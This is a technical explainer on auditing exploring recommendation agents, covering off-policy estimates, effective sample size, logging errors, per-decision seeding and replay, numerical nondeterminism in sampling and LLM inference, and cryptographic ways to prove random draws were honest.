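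In Jeunen's experiment, the estimates converged on the true value as the simulated log grew from a hundred records to a million. However, a softmax policy with ten actions generated the log, and Thompson sampling was the policy being evaluated, so the Thompson sampling probabilities were in the numerator of the weights. When an auditor works from a Thompson sampling agent's own log, those probabilities are in the denominator, where a small absolute error in a rare action's probability can change the weight enormously.

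Agents that recommend several items at once raise a similar problem. If the order of the items doesn't matter, the probability of a set is the sum of the probabilities of every order in which the agent could have picked its items, and ten items have 3.6 million orders. *Quotient DAGs for Off-Policy Evaluation* (Xie and He, 2026) computes the exact sum without listing the orders by merging all partial lists that contain the same items. This works when the agent's next pick depends on which items it has already picked but not on their order.

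### How much a log is worth

Two logs of equal length can differ greatly in how much they reveal about a policy. The usual measure is the effective sample size,

n_e = (w_1 + … + w_n)² / (w_1² + … + w_n²).

If all the weights are equal, n_e equals n. Suppose 600 readers visit the headline site and 100 of them see B. For the policy "everyone sees B", each of those 100 readers has a weight of 6 and the rest have a weight of 0, so n_e = 600²/(100 · 36) = 100.

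Karampatziakis, Kochman and colleagues (2019), in *Lessons from Contextual Bandit Learning in a Customer Support Bot*, found the effective sample size useful when they worked on Microsoft's Virtual Agent, which decides whether to answer a customer's query directly or ask for clarification. In their example, an epsilon-greedy policy with 20 actions and ε = 0.1 produces the log, and the new policy agrees with the logging policy half the time and otherwise acts randomly. The effective sample size is then only 1% of the number of records.

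The logging policy gives its most likely action a probability of 0.905 and every other action 0.005. The new policy chooses one of the other actions in half the cases. In those cases, only one record in 200 contains the new policy's action, and that record gets a weight of 200. The average squared weight is 0.5/0.905 + 0.5/0.005, or about 100, so 100,000 records have an effective sample size of about 1,000.

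This calculation assumes that the new policy always chooses the same action in a given context. If it instead randomises afresh each time, the favourite has a probability of 0.525 and each other action 0.025. No weight then exceeds 5, and by the same formula the log keeps about 37% of its value. A policy that always chooses an action that is rare in the log is therefore much harder to evaluate than one that spreads its probability across several actions.

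Karampatziakis and colleagues replaced epsilon-greedy with a scheme that gave plausible actions higher probabilities than implausible ones, and their estimates became much more precise. They also trained new policies to stay close to the logging policy, which raised the effective sample size as much as fivefold with little effect on the average reward.

Thompson sampling also concentrates its exploration on plausible options, but as it learns, its log becomes less informative about the others. After 298 trials of each headline, the probability of choosing B was below one in a billion, so later records would contain almost no information about B. An operator can keep the log useful by setting a minimum probability for every action, but this has a drawback, which is quantified in a later section.

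### How logging errors corrupt an audit

Agarwal and colleagues used a day of MSN data to simulate several errors they had met in practice. They introduced each error into the training records, trained a policy on those records, and compared the policy's estimated performance on them with its performance on later, clean records. With correct logs, the two figures agreed to within 5%.

| Error | Simulation | Gap between the two estimates |
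|---|---|---|
| Feature changed after the decision | Browsing history reset in 20% of records | 1.2 times |
| Rewards released at different speeds | Clicks on two popular articles moved ahead of the rest | 1.3 times |
| Feature deleted | User demographics removed | 2.4 times |
| Action overridden downstream | 10% of actions replaced | 3.0 times |
| Decision fed back as a feature | Marker added to the chosen action | 8.7 times |

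Features often change because the log stores a reference to a database entry that another process keeps updating. If an auditor is evaluating the policy "show B to new readers only", and the entry now shows a long browsing history for someone who was new at the time, the auditor will wrongly treat her as a returning reader. Recalculating the action probability from the altered context will also give a wrong weight.

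An editor or a business rule may override the agent's choice. The log may then pair the replacement with the probability of the original choice. Suppose editors force headline B on a random 10% of readers, and the true click rates are 60% for A and 50% for B. The weights for "everyone sees B" will average 1.1 instead of 1, and those for "everyone sees A" will average 0.9. The audit will therefore estimate click rates of 55% for B and 54% for A, and recommend the worse headline.

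Logging the final action doesn't solve this by itself, because its true probability depends on how often the rule applies. Karampatziakis and colleagues redesigned the system so that the business rules first remove forbidden actions and the agent then chooses among the rest. If a customer asks for a human, for example, no other action is available. Nothing overrides the agent's choice afterwards, so the probability it gave that choice is the right one to log.

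The largest gap arose when information about the decision leaked into the context, marking the action the agent had chosen. A policy trained on such data can learn to pick whichever action is marked. It then picks the logged action in every record, and its IPS estimate becomes the sum of the average rewards of all the actions. For the two headlines, that is 60% + 50%, or 1.1 clicks per reader. With dozens of articles, the overestimate can be far larger. When the policy goes live, the marker doesn't exist because the agent hasn't chosen yet. Including the logged action probability among the features causes the same problem.

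The software can also calculate the wrong probability. *StreamingBandit; Experimenting with Bandit Policies* (Kruijswijk, van Emden and colleagues, 2016) presents a tool that returns a probability with each action. Its sample code for epsilon-greedy, with two options and ε = 0.1, uses 0.05 when the agent explores and 0.9 when it exploits. But the agent can choose the leading option either way, so that option's probability is 0.95 in both cases. With the sample code's figures, the option's inverse-probability weights average 0.9/0.9 + 0.05/0.05 = 2, so an audit would estimate its reward at twice the true value.

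### Bounds that hold while the agent learns

An ordinary 95% confidence interval is valid only for a sample size the analyst chose in advance. An auditor who recalculates it every week, and stops when the result looks conclusive, will be wrong more than 5% of the time. A 95% confidence sequence avoids this problem by giving an interval for every sample size, with a probability of at least 95% that all of them contain the true value. The auditor can therefore check the results as often as she likes and stop at any time.

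The construction works like a series of bets. To test whether B's click rate could be 10%, the auditor starts with a stake of 1 and, for each record, multiplies it by

1 + λ·(w·r − 0.1),

where λ is the size of her bet, which she chooses before she sees the record. If the rate really is 10%, the weighted reward w·r averages 0.1 and the game is fair. A fair game that starts at 1 has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20, so if her stake gets that far she can rule out 10% permanently. Take the batch in which two of the ten readers saw B and both clicked. With λ = 1, each click multiplies her stake by 6.9 and each of the other eight records multiplies it by 0.9, which makes 20.5. The same ten records that gave an estimate of 120% support a lower bound just above 10%.

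*Off-policy Confidence Sequences* (2021) developed this approach for logs from a fixed policy. *Anytime-valid off-policy inference for contextual bandits* (Waudby-Smith, Wu and colleagues, 2022) extended it to agents that learn while they collect the data. The extension covers Thompson sampling if the operator can calculate its probabilities, but it doesn't cover UCB. It works without a limit on the weights, and its bound depends on the variation in the data, which helps when a few weights are huge. In the paper's example, a trial gives a new treatment to most patients with probability 1/5 but to a small high-risk group with probability 1/1,000. Most weights for the new treatment are 5, so a bound based on the largest possible weight, 1,000, would be needlessly wide. *Target-Aware Sequential Inference* (2026) builds on this work to design a single stream of data that can be used to answer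 questions about several target populations.

The guarantee requires each logged probability to be correct given everything earlier in the log. This fails if the site makes one pair of draws for a whole batch and logs 1/6 for all ten readers. Once the first reader has seen B, the other nine will see it with probability 1. Waudby-Smith and colleagues also assume that past actions don't affect future contexts or rewards. That may not hold in HeartSteps, where a user who has already had four suggestions today may ignore the fifth. The interval would then describe how another policy would do at each point given the suggestions the app actually sent, not how it would have done from the start.

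*Anytime-valid Optimal Policy Identification* (Molitor, 2026) uses these bounds to compare several policies when the analyst cannot control the agent. A policy drops out when its upper bound falls below another policy's lower bound. Molitor applied the method to an experiment on 15,292 social media users in Kenya and Nigeria, to find which of eight treatments would work best if everyone received it. A contextual bandit assigned the treatments, most of which were meant to reduce the sharing of misinformation. Two treatments, a training video and one set of tips, dropped out after about 1,000 users, and three remained at the end. The method assumes that each policy's average reward stays constant, which may not be true if people tire of a treatment.

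### Policies that nobody ran

An auditor with the seed can replay the seventh reader's decision, but she needs the logged probabilities to estimate what another policy would have done. Given the seed, B's probability was 1 and A's was 0, so the seed provides no weights for that estimate. Suppose she thinks the site should never show a headline that has had no clicks, which in this batch means showing everyone A. If eight of the ten readers saw A and five of them clicked, each click has a weight of 1.2, the inverse of A's logged probability, and the estimated click rate under her rule is 5 · 1.2/10 = 60%.

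She can use the same records to evaluate any number of other rules, including ones she thinks of after the incident. According to Agarwal and colleagues, the error grows only with the logarithm of the number of rules, and the data needed for 21 conventional A/B tests can be enough to evaluate a billion rules. This works only if every action has a reasonable probability throughout the log.

Estimating what a different learning agent would have earned is harder, because that agent would have collected different data and learned different things from it. *Bandit Simulation for Average Reward Inference* (2026) reports that existing off-policy intervals tend to miss the true value too often in this case. It proposes fitting a simulator to the log, running the other agent in it, and widening the interval to allow for the simulator's errors. The log must still come from a known policy, and the auditor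 must make assumptions about how rewards vary that she wouldn't need to evaluate a fixed rule by weighting.

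## Seeding the draws and replaying a decision

An auditor who has the logged probability of 1/6 knows how likely the seventh reader was to see headline B. To reproduce that decision, she also needs the random draw, the inputs the agent used and the exact version of its policy. Microsoft's Decision Service, the system behind the personalised MSN homepage, stores enough information to do this in a few small fields.

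### One generator for each decision

Agarwal and colleagues split the software that chooses an action into two layers. In the lower layer, an exploration policy takes the context and outputs a probability for each action. The upper layer draws an action using those probabilities. All the exploration policies share the upper layer, so the code that uses random numbers is in one place.

On the two-headline site, the lower layer would output a probability of 5/6 for A and 1/6 for B. The upper layer could then draw a number u uniformly between 0 and 1 and show A if u is below 5/6 and B otherwise. If the seventh reader's u was 0.91, she saw B.

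An operator can fit Thompson sampling into the two-layer design by calculating the probabilities first, as described in the previous section, and leaving the single draw of u to the upper layer. Each headline has the same chance as before, but the replay is simpler because it doesn't have to reproduce draws from a beta distribution. Libraries differ in how they turn random bits into such draws, and a new version of a library may produce a different draw from the same seed.

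For each decision, the Decision Service starts a new pseudorandom generator seeded with the event's key and the application's ID. It already uses the key to attach the reward later, so the seed adds almost nothing to the log.

The usual alternative is a single generator for the whole site, with each request taking the next number in its sequence. If two requests swap places in the queue, they also swap numbers. A missing request does more damage because it shifts the numbers for all later requests. If the site served a thousand readers and lost the record of the first, the replay would give every later reader the number that belonged to the reader before her. When B has a probability of 1/6, two unrelated numbers lead to different headlines with probability 2 · 1/6 · 5/6, or about 28%. The replay would therefore pick the wrong headline for more than a quarter of the readers, although the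 total number who saw B would be about right.

With one generator per event, the seventh reader's u depends only on her key and the application ID, not on how many requests came before hers or which server handled it. MSN's front-end servers make their own decisions and together handle thousands of requests per second. If they shared one sequence, they would all have to fetch their next number from the same place.

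The order of the actions still matters, because u selects a position in a list. If the replay lists B before A, a u of 0.91 selects A.

The application ID keeps different uses of the service from making matching draws. Suppose two segments of a page used only the same event key as the seed, and each had a usual option with probability 5/6 and a rarer one with probability 1/6. A reader with a u of 0.91 would get the rarer option in both segments, and a reader with a u of 0.4 would get it in neither. Nobody would see one rare option without the other, so an analyst couldn't tell which one had led to a click.

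### Rebuilding the policy

The replay also needs the policy that gave B its probability of 1/6. The Decision Service stores every policy under a unique ID and records that ID with each decision. The time of the decision would not identify the policy, because each server downloads new policies at intervals, and two servers may be using different versions at the same moment. MSN's servers received a new policy every five minutes, or 288 a day. At a thousand requests per second, each policy would make about 300,000 decisions.

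To check the policy itself, an auditor has to repeat the learning that produced it. For the two-headline agent, the order of events within an update doesn't matter, because the agent only counts clicks and non-clicks. Order does matter for many other learners, such as one that starts with an estimate of 0.5 and moves it halfway towards each new reward. A click followed by a non-click takes its estimate to 0.75 and then to 0.375. In the opposite order, the estimate goes to 0.25 and then to 0.625.

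Events can reach the Decision Service's learner out of order when several machines handle them, so the service records the order in which the learner processed them. It also records changes to the learner's settings. MSN, for example, resets the learning rate every day to help the policy keep up with the news. The learning rate determines how much each new event changes the policy.

Agarwal and colleagues found some faults just by looking for the first point where the replay differed from the original run. In one case this revealed that the system had dropped data. Replay was most valuable for finding bugs in the learning software, which engineers usually treat as a black box. One MSN model performed badly after the team initialised it from another model whose training data covered too narrow a range. This triggered a bug in the learning software that reset the minimum and maximum predictions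 to values incompatible with the actual rewards, which were −1 and 0. Because the team could reproduce the whole run, they could quickly rule out their own components.

They had not tested full replay with a learner spread over several machines, because even their largest deployment ran on a single core. They expected recording the machines' configuration to be enough in principle. The operator would also have to fix or record the order in which the machines' results are added, because that order affects rounding.

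### When decisions share a seed

Programs outside bandit learning also reseed before each piece of work. In *Eliminating the Variability of Cross-Validation Results with LIBLINEAR*, Sukhoy and Stoytchev (2019) recommend that when a classifier is tested repeatedly on several parallel threads, each thread reseed its generator before each repetition. The seed can come from a hash of the test data. They describe using the same seed every time as the simplest approach, but in an exploring agent that would give every user the same u.

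Karampatziakis and colleagues deliberately reused draws in Microsoft's support bot, because they found that its random choices conflicted with what users expected. A customer might retype a query to try another option from the bot's list, and would need to see the same list again. The researchers seeded the draw with the customer's ID joined to the text of the query, so that a repeated query gets the same u.

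The answer is certain to stay the same only until the next update, which for this bot might come once a day. On the headline site, an update might raise B's probability from 1/6 to 3/10, which lowers the threshold for B from 0.83 to 0.7. A returning reader with a u of 0.91 still sees B, but one with a u of 0.75 switches from A to B. With two options, the share of returning users whose option changes equals the change in probability, which here is 13%.

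Including the query in the seed also spreads exploration more fairly across customers. If the seed contained only the customer's ID, a customer with a u of 0.99 would get the last option on the list for every query she typed.

An earlier version of the bot used a supposedly unique ID from a front-end system. When the ID suddenly became blank for a large fraction of the data, the team's offline estimates stopped matching the online results. The team has since added statistical tests to detect such problems.

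If the headline site used only the reader's ID as the seed, every reader with a blank ID would get the same u, say 0.5. All of them would see A as long as A's probability stayed above 0.5. The fault would persist after each update, because a blank ID would always produce the same u. For these readers, the agent would stop exploring and could get stuck on a poor option, as the greedy agent can.

The log would still give B a probability of 1/6 for each of these readers. An audit of their records alone would estimate a click rate of zero for "everyone sees B", because none of them saw it. For "everyone sees A", it would multiply each click by 1.2 and turn a true rate of 60% into 72%. If the shared u had been 0.91 and B's true rate were 50%, the estimate for B would have been about 300%. These estimates are correct when averaged over all possible values of u, but the auditor has only one log.

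Sharing on a smaller scale leaves the estimate usable but makes the error bars too narrow. Suppose groups of g readers share a draw, everyone's clicks are otherwise independent, and B's true click rate is 50%. With n readers, the variance of the estimated click rate for "everyone sees B" is

(1.5 + 1.25·g) / n.

The 1.5 comes from the randomness of the clicks, which sharing doesn't affect. The 1.25 comes from the random choice of headline, which the site now makes only n/g times. With g = 1, the formula gives 2.75/n, as in the previous section. With g = 10, it gives 14/n, so the auditor needs about five times as many readers for the same precision. If she overlooks the sharing, her usual confidence interval will be less than half as wide as it should be. She can correct this by treating each group as a single observation, if the log records which decisions shared a seed.

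Repeated queries also undermine the confidence sequences in the previous section, because until the next update the bot repeats its earlier answer with probability 1, whatever probability the policy assigns to it. An auditor who wants to use these bounds should keep only the first record of each repeated query.

Two simple checks can catch a failing ID. The first is to count the distinct seeds, which should nearly equal the number of decisions that were meant to be independent. The second is to compare how often the agent chose an action with the sum of its logged probabilities for that action. Among 600 readers for whom B had a probability of 1/6, about 100 should have seen B, with a standard deviation of 9. If all 600 had blank IDs, the count would be 0 or 600. The second check is less sensitive when only a few readers share each seed. If they shared seeds in pairs, for example, the standard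 deviation would rise only to 13.

Anyone who knows the key, the application ID and the policy can recompute the draw, but an operator who can choose the key could try different keys until one gave the result she wanted. The next section covers ways to rule this out.

### Inputs that change after the decision

A replay with the right seed and policy will still be wrong if the inputs have changed. HeartSteps, the physical activity app, considers a user's recent step count when deciding whether to send a suggestion. In one deployment, communication delays meant that recent counts sometimes hadn't arrived when the agent had to decide, so it used imputed (estimated) counts instead. Ghosh and colleagues report that the system didn't log these estimates and overwrote them with the real counts when those arrived. The stored data then described the user more accurately but no longer showed what the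 agent had used, so researchers who later analysed the deployment could not reconstruct the agent's decision parameters at those times.

A replay may not expose this kind of error. Suppose an imputed count led the agent to send a suggestion with probability 0.6, and the real count would have made it 0.3. With the original seed, the replay gives the wrong action only when u falls between 0.3 and 0.6. In the other 70% of cases, it gives the right action even though its input is wrong. An auditor should therefore compare the recomputed probabilities with the logged ones, as well as the actions, because 0.3 and 0.6 differ whatever the value of u.

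Checking a replay by comparing actions alone requires many decisions. On the headline site, a replay with unrelated draws would still match the original headline 72% of the time, but the chance of it matching twenty times in a row would be about 0.15%.

Two other health apps had better records. Oralytics works with a connected toothbrush and decides twice a day whether to send a prompt about brushing. MiWaves, which aims to help young adults reduce their cannabis use, also decides twice a day. For both, researchers recomputed the model's parameters after each update from the stored data and matched them against those logged during the trial, confirming that every update was reproducible.

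This was easier in MiWaves because its agent used a simple Bayesian model whose updates have an exact formula. More complicated models need an iterative approximation, which may stop at a slightly different point or fail to converge. Ghosh and colleagues recommend checking before deployment that the update code gives consistent results from logged inputs, then repeating the check on the real data afterwards.

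During the MiWaves pilot, the developers found and fixed a bug that made the agent mistake the time of day. They gave the corrected software a new version number and recorded the change. To replay a decision from before the fix, an auditor has to run the version with the bug. The corrected version would show what the agent should have done, which helps explain an incident but doesn't reproduce the original decision.

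When the Oralytics agent couldn't retrieve the data it needed, the system fell back on choosing among the available options with equal probability. The log has to identify these decisions, because running the agent's policy would give the wrong probabilities for them. The toothbrush had no memory of its own, so when its connection failed, some brushing data was lost for good. The log can then preserve only what the agent received, which is enough to replay the decision but not to find out whether the user had brushed her teeth.

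Ghosh and colleagues also recommend recording the time on both the user's device and the server, since a delayed message can otherwise appear to describe a later event. If there is too much raw sensor data to keep, the operator can store the summaries that the agent used and the code that produced them. The operator may not have access to all of the processing. For example, the maker of a commercial fitness tracker can change how it counts steps without telling the app's developers. The logged count is still enough for a replay, but nobody can recompute it from the user's movements.

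### What to log

The Decision Service's design and the lessons from the health apps suggest the following minimum.

| What to record | Why a replay needs it |
|---|---|
| Event key, application ID and the type of generator | To recompute the draw |
| The context as the agent used it, with imputed values marked | Later data may give different probabilities |
| The available actions, in order | The same draw can select a different action from a reordered list |
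| Policy ID and software version, including the code that prepares the inputs | To run the policy that was in use, including any bugs |
| The probability of every action, and the draw itself | To tell an error in the policy from an error in the draw |
| The action the user received, and whether a fallback chose it | The agent may not have made the decision |
| The reward and when it arrived | To repeat the learning |
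| For each update, the starting parameters, the events in processing order, any change of settings and the resulting parameters | To check each update separately |
| The libraries and hardware | The same calculation can give different results elsewhere |

Recording the draw is redundant if the generator works as expected, but the draw takes up only a few bytes and lets an auditor check the generator. Storing the parameters before and after each update is also partly redundant, but it lets her start from any update instead of repeating the whole history, and it stops an error in one update from affecting her check of the next.

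### The same seed but a different draw

Even with all these records, a replay can fail because of how the software turns a seed into a draw. In *Non-Deterministic Behavior of Thompson Sampling with Linear Payoffs*, Kilitcioglu and Kadioglu (2022) showed that a standard and seemingly correct implementation of this popular algorithm is not deterministic. In their experiments on recommendation benchmarks, the fault affected performance metrics as well as reproducibility. They warn that it can easily go unnoticed and that it casts doubt on published results.

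The algorithm, linear Thompson sampling, describes each option by a list of features and predicts its reward as a weighted sum of them. The agent is uncertain about the weights, so it draws a plausible set and picks the option with the highest predicted reward. In the notation of Abeille and Lazaric (2016), in *Linear Thompson Sampling Revisited*, the drawn weights are

θ̃ = θ̂ + β·V^(−1/2)·η.

Here θ̂ is the agent's best estimate of the weights, β sets the amount of exploration, and V is a matrix that grows as the agent collects data. The seed fixes η, a list of independent random numbers. To give the draws the right correlations, the software multiplies η by a matrix A for which A·Aᵀ = V⁻¹. Many matrices satisfy this equation. They all produce draws with the same distribution, but different matrices turn the same η into different draws.

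This step is a likely source of the fault, because it causes the same symptoms in other software. *When good pseudorandom numbers go bad* (Navarro, 2025) describes how Navarro's colleagues ran simulations in R and got completely different random numbers on different machines, despite setting the same seed. To reproduce the problem on one machine, she changed the entries of a four-by-four covariance matrix by about one part in a trillion, a difference that rounding can cause. With the same seed, the original matrix gave the draw (−0.44, 0.26, 0.85, −2.29) and the altered one gave (0.29, 0.59, −0.26, −2.39). If these were the scores of four options, an agent would choose the third option on one machine and the second on the other.

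The R function builds A from the matrix's eigenvectors, the directions along which the uncertainty splits into independent parts. An eigenvector is equally valid with its sign reversed. The tiny change in the matrix reversed the sign of one eigenvector, which reversed that direction's contribution to the draw. When Navarro drew a single normal number instead, a similar change in its standard deviation altered the result by only about 2 parts in 10 trillion.

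Reversing an eigenvector's sign can change an agent's choice even when the seed is the same. Suppose the scores of two options each have a standard deviation of 1 and a correlation of 0.5. One eigenvector moves both scores together and has no effect on the choice. The other moves them in opposite directions, and its contribution to the difference between them is a standard normal number z, which the seed fixes. If option A leads by 1 on average, the agent picks A when 1 + z is positive. With the second eigenvector's sign reversed, it picks A when 1 − z is positive. Both versions have an 84% probability of picking A, but they choose different options when z is above 1 or below −1, which happens 32% of the time.

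Both versions follow the correct probabilities, so no statistical test of the agent's choices would detect the fault. An off-policy estimate from either log would also be valid. The fault affects only people who try to repeat a particular decision or run.

It can also occur on a single machine. A 2012 discussion on the mailing list of the Python library NumPy, *strange behavior of numpy.random.multivariate_normal, ticket:1842*, includes a short program that decomposes the same ten-by-ten matrix ten times. It uses singular value decomposition, which splits a matrix into directions and a size for each. The results differed, although each was correct. Nine of this matrix's ten sizes are equal, so any nine perpendicular directions within the corresponding nine-dimensional space are equally valid. Rounding errors, which depended on where the data lay in memory, determined which set the program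 returned.

A new linear Thompson sampling agent is in this position. It usually starts equally uncertain in every direction, and each observation reduces its uncertainty in one. With ten features, nine directions still have the same uncertainty after the first observation. The fault is therefore most likely to appear early in a run, when the agent explores most and a different choice has the greatest effect on what it learns next.

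Pauli Virtanen, a contributor to the NumPy discussion, argued against changing the decomposition. In a message quoted by josef.pktd (2012) in *strange behavior of numpy.random.multivariate_normal, ticket:1842*, he pointed out that the decomposition guarantees only that its parts multiply back to the original matrix and that the sizes are sorted. He argued that an algorithm that relies on anything more is wrong, which implies that the fix belongs in the code that makes the draw.

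One repair is to use the Cholesky decomposition, which finds a triangular matrix A with positive numbers on its diagonal. Each valid covariance matrix has exactly one such A, so there is no choice of sign or direction. A also changes only slightly when the covariance matrix does, unless that matrix is close to singular. In the NumPy discussion, one user found that Cholesky gave identical results in every run. Kern (2012), in *strange behavior of numpy.random.multivariate_normal, ticket:1842*, replied that they would need to check different matrix sizes and different builds of the underlying software. His caution was reasonable, because a unique answer in exact arithmetic doesn't guarantee that every computer will produce the same last digit.

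The symmetric square root also works. It uses each eigenvector twice, so a reversed sign cancels out, and it stays the same whichever eigenvectors the software picks when several directions have the same uncertainty.

The two-layer design avoids most of the problem without either repair. In the example, both versions of the agent give A a probability of 84%, so the same u leads to the same choice. If the calculated probabilities differ by one part in a trillion, u has about a one-in-a-trillion chance of falling between them. The design works less well when the operator estimates the probabilities by simulation, because the simulated draws can differ between machines. With a thousand repetitions, two estimates of a probability near 1/6 typically differ by about 0.01, so roughly one decision in a hundred would change.

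### Results that depend on server load

In large neural networks, rounding can also change the probabilities themselves by enough to matter. Horace He and Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, demonstrated this in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025). They sent a language model the same prompt a thousand times and got 80 different answers, even though the model used greedy decoding, which always takes the most likely next token (a word or part of a word). Greedy decoding uses no random draws, so a wrong seed could not have caused the differences.

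The cause was batching, as with the image-generating models described earlier. Batch size depends on how busy the server is. With a large batch, each processor can work through whole sums by itself. A small batch would leave some processors idle, so the software may split each sum into parts and then add up the partial results.

Rounding can make the two methods disagree in the last digits. A large model performs an enormous number of such sums, and each layer works on the rounded results of the one before.

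A difference this small changes the output only when two tokens are almost equally likely, but a long answer will probably contain such near-ties. If each token has one chance in a thousand of changing, an answer of a thousand tokens has a 63% chance of at least one change. After the first change, the model is continuing a different text, so the rest of the answer may differ too.

An exploring agent has this problem if it uses a large model to describe the context or score the options. The seed fixes u but not the probabilities that determine which action u selects. If other users' requests shift A's probability from 0.912 to 0.908, a reader with a u of 0.91 sees B instead of A. The chance of such a change is only 0.4% for any one reader, but at a thousand requests per second it would happen four times a second.

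Several software libraries have settings for repeatable arithmetic, but with limited guarantees. According to Intel's *Developer Guide* for its mathematics library, one mode gives bit-for-bit identical results when the same computation runs repeatedly on the same model of GPU. The mode covers only certain operations, including matrix multiplication, and results may differ between kinds of GPU. Such a guarantee also doesn't help when the batch changes, because a batch of eight requests is a different computation from a batch of nine.

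According to PyTorch's documentation, some of its operations use random numbers internally, including one that computes an approximate singular value decomposition, so calling them twice in a row with the same input can give different results. If the agent takes its own draws from the same generator, such an operation will also shift every later draw. Using a separate generator for each decision prevents this.

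Batch-invariant computation keeps other users' requests from affecting the result by adding up the numbers for each request in a fixed order, whatever the size of the batch. The software must do this in every operation that combines numbers across a request, including matrix multiplication and attention, the step in which a language model relates each token to earlier ones. When He and Thinking Machines Lab repeated their experiment with batch-invariant operations, all thousand answers were identical.

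The fixed order makes the system slower because the software can no longer choose the fastest way to split the work for each batch. In a test with a smaller model, a thousand requests took 26 seconds with the ordinary software and 55 seconds with the first batch-invariant version. An improved attention step cut this to 42 seconds, still 62% longer than with the ordinary software. The slowdown varies widely with the model and the hardware. According to PyTorch's documentation, deterministic operations are often slower but can save development time by making experiments and debugging easier.

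An operator can't avoid the slowdown by using the slower mode only for replays. The order of the sums behind the original decision depended on the batch, so a replay with a fixed order may give slightly different probabilities. To reproduce the model's output exactly, the operator has to use batch-invariant operations for the original decision too, or record the whole batch and rerun it on the same kind of hardware. Rerunning the batch requires other users' data, which the auditor may have no right to see.

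To replay an agent's choice, logging the probabilities it was drawn from takes less storage than logging the context. For a page with 30 articles, the probabilities take up 240 bytes per decision, or about 21 gigabytes a day at a thousand decisions per second. The MSN context, with about a thousand features per article, takes up far more. An auditor can recompute the action exactly from the logged probabilities and the seed. She can check the model separately by rerunning it and comparing its probabilities with the logged ones, allowing for rounding. A difference of 0.004 could be due to the batch, but a difference of 0.3, as in the HeartSteps example, would mean that she has the wrong input or the wrong version of the model.

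## Proving that the draws were honest

A replay shows that the logged seed leads to the logged action, but not how the operator chose the seed. An operator who controls the seeds can try several, keep the one that gives the result they want, and record that result as exploration. Cryptographic methods can rule out most manipulation of this kind, but each still requires trusting someone.

### Redrawing until the result suits

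Suppose the headline site's operator wants a particular reader to see B, perhaps because a sponsor is paying for it. B's probability is 1/6, so if the operator tries 13 event keys, there is a better than 90% chance that at least one gives B. The operator then logs that key. The policy and probability in the record are genuine, and a replay gives B. In *Randomization and Fair Judgment in Law and Science*, Stern, Simplicio and colleagues (2020) call this rerandomization. Their example is an official who films a lottery draw twice and broadcasts only the recording with the better result.

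Perfect reproducibility doesn't prove that the operator chose the seed honestly. *EigenAI* (2026) describes a service for running language models that lets users check any output against the seed in the operator's receipt. In 10,000 runs on two machines, every result matched. But the operator could still have tried other seeds before issuing a receipt.

*Accountable Algorithms* (Kroll, Huey and colleagues, 2017) argues that systems using chance need special safeguards because any result the random step could have produced looks valid. If a decision depends on a coin that lands heads 99 times in 100, nobody can show that a result of tails was improper. Computers also make it easier to repeat a draw until it gives the desired result, because they can try thousands or millions of numbers in minutes, while a tumbler of lottery balls yields only a few an hour.

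Counting the outcomes may not expose the cheating either. Among 600 readers, the site can show B to exactly 100, as the logged probabilities predict, and still choose which 100. Suppose half the readers are regular visitors, who click on B 80% of the time, and the others click on it 20% of the time. If the site shows B only to regular visitors, an audit will estimate that B would get an 80% click rate if everyone saw it, when the true rate is 50%. The auditor could catch this by counting how many readers in each group saw B, but only if the log records who is a regular visitor.

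The main example in *Accountable Algorithms* is the US Diversity Visa Lottery, which grants 50,000 visas a year to people from countries that send few immigrants. The State Department groups applicants by region, puts each group in random order and takes people from the top. Its software apparently got random numbers from the computer's operating system, so nobody could repeat a draw. Some applicants suspected favouritism, and people who thought a winner had secretly worked for the United States could retaliate.

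Kroll and colleagues explain why openness alone would not prove that the draw was honest. The code doesn't show which run produced the published list, and publishing the applications would expose the applicants. If the department published anonymous record numbers instead, it could assign the winning numbers to its favourites afterwards.

### Committing to a seed

Their redesign relies on cryptographic commitments, which work like sealed envelopes. The headline site could pick a secret seed, S, and publish a short fingerprint of it, computed with a hash function. Nobody can feasibly work back from the fingerprint to S, and the site can't find another seed with the same fingerprint. When the site later reveals S, anyone can hash it and check that the fingerprints match. If S is a short number, though, an outsider could find it by hashing every possibility. *A Fair, Traceable, Auditable and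 Participatory Randomization Tool for Legal Systems* (Silva, Simplicio and colleagues, 2020) prevents this by hashing the secret together with a long random mask.

The site commits to the seed S before any readers arrive, then computes each draw by hashing S with the event key. It can't change S after seeing who has come, but it can try many seeds before it commits. If it knows the event keys of ten readers in advance and wants all ten to see B, about one seed in 60 million gives that result. At a million seeds a second, the search takes about a minute.

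A commitment also doesn't guarantee that the site will open it. The site may say it has lost S, and an overseer can then only penalise the failure and assume the worst.

### Proving one draw at a time

With a plain commitment, nobody can check a draw until the site reveals S, and then anyone with the event keys can compute all the draws. A verifiable random function (VRF) avoids both problems. The site generates a secret key and publishes a matching public key. It uses the secret key and an event key to calculate a random-looking number and a proof. The reader can check the proof with the public key but can't calculate anyone else's number.

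According to *RFC 9381*, the VRF specification, nobody can feasibly prove two different outputs for the same public key and input. The seventh reader can therefore confirm immediately that her u was 0.91, and the site can't produce a different u for the same event.

But it can assign her a different event key. Yeoh, Rethinasamy and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable Random Sampling*, point out that publishing the public key fixes the whole function, so the holder of the secret key can calculate any output in advance. A holder who also chooses the inputs, or colludes with whoever does, can look for inputs that produce convenient outputs. The site could also try many secret keys before publishing a public one. The internet standards body IETF (2022) warned in a draft of the specification that some VRFs resist collisions only if the key's creator is trustworthy. If the creator is dishonest, two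 readers might get the same draw.

### Random numbers from outside

A public randomness beacon supplies numbers that the site can't choose. NIST, the US standards institute, runs one that publishes 512 random bits every 60 seconds. Each release has a time stamp, a signature and a hash of the previous release, so even NIST can't secretly change an old value. If the site commits to S and then mixes it with the next beacon value, it can't choose S in advance to get the draws it wants.

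Boing Boing's *An accountable algorithm for running a secure random checkpoint* (2012) applies the same idea to security checks. The TSA, the US agency that screens air passengers, commits to a secret value before rolling dice in public, so it can't pick a secret that cancels out the roll.

The beacon's operator could still leak values early or discard ones it dislikes before publication. Kroll and colleagues note that some people distrust NIST's beacon because NIST once standardised a random number generator that very likely contained a National Security Agency backdoor. Physical draws can fail without any cheating. Stern and colleagues recall that in the Vietnam draft lottery, officials drew birthdays from an urn in public, but the draw favoured dates late in the year, whose balls had gone in last.

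Several parties can also produce a random number together. In Silva and colleagues' protocol for assigning court cases to judges, each party commits to a number. Once all have committed, they reveal their numbers, add them up, divide the sum by the number of judges and use the remainder to pick the judge. The result is uniformly random if at least one party chose its number at random.

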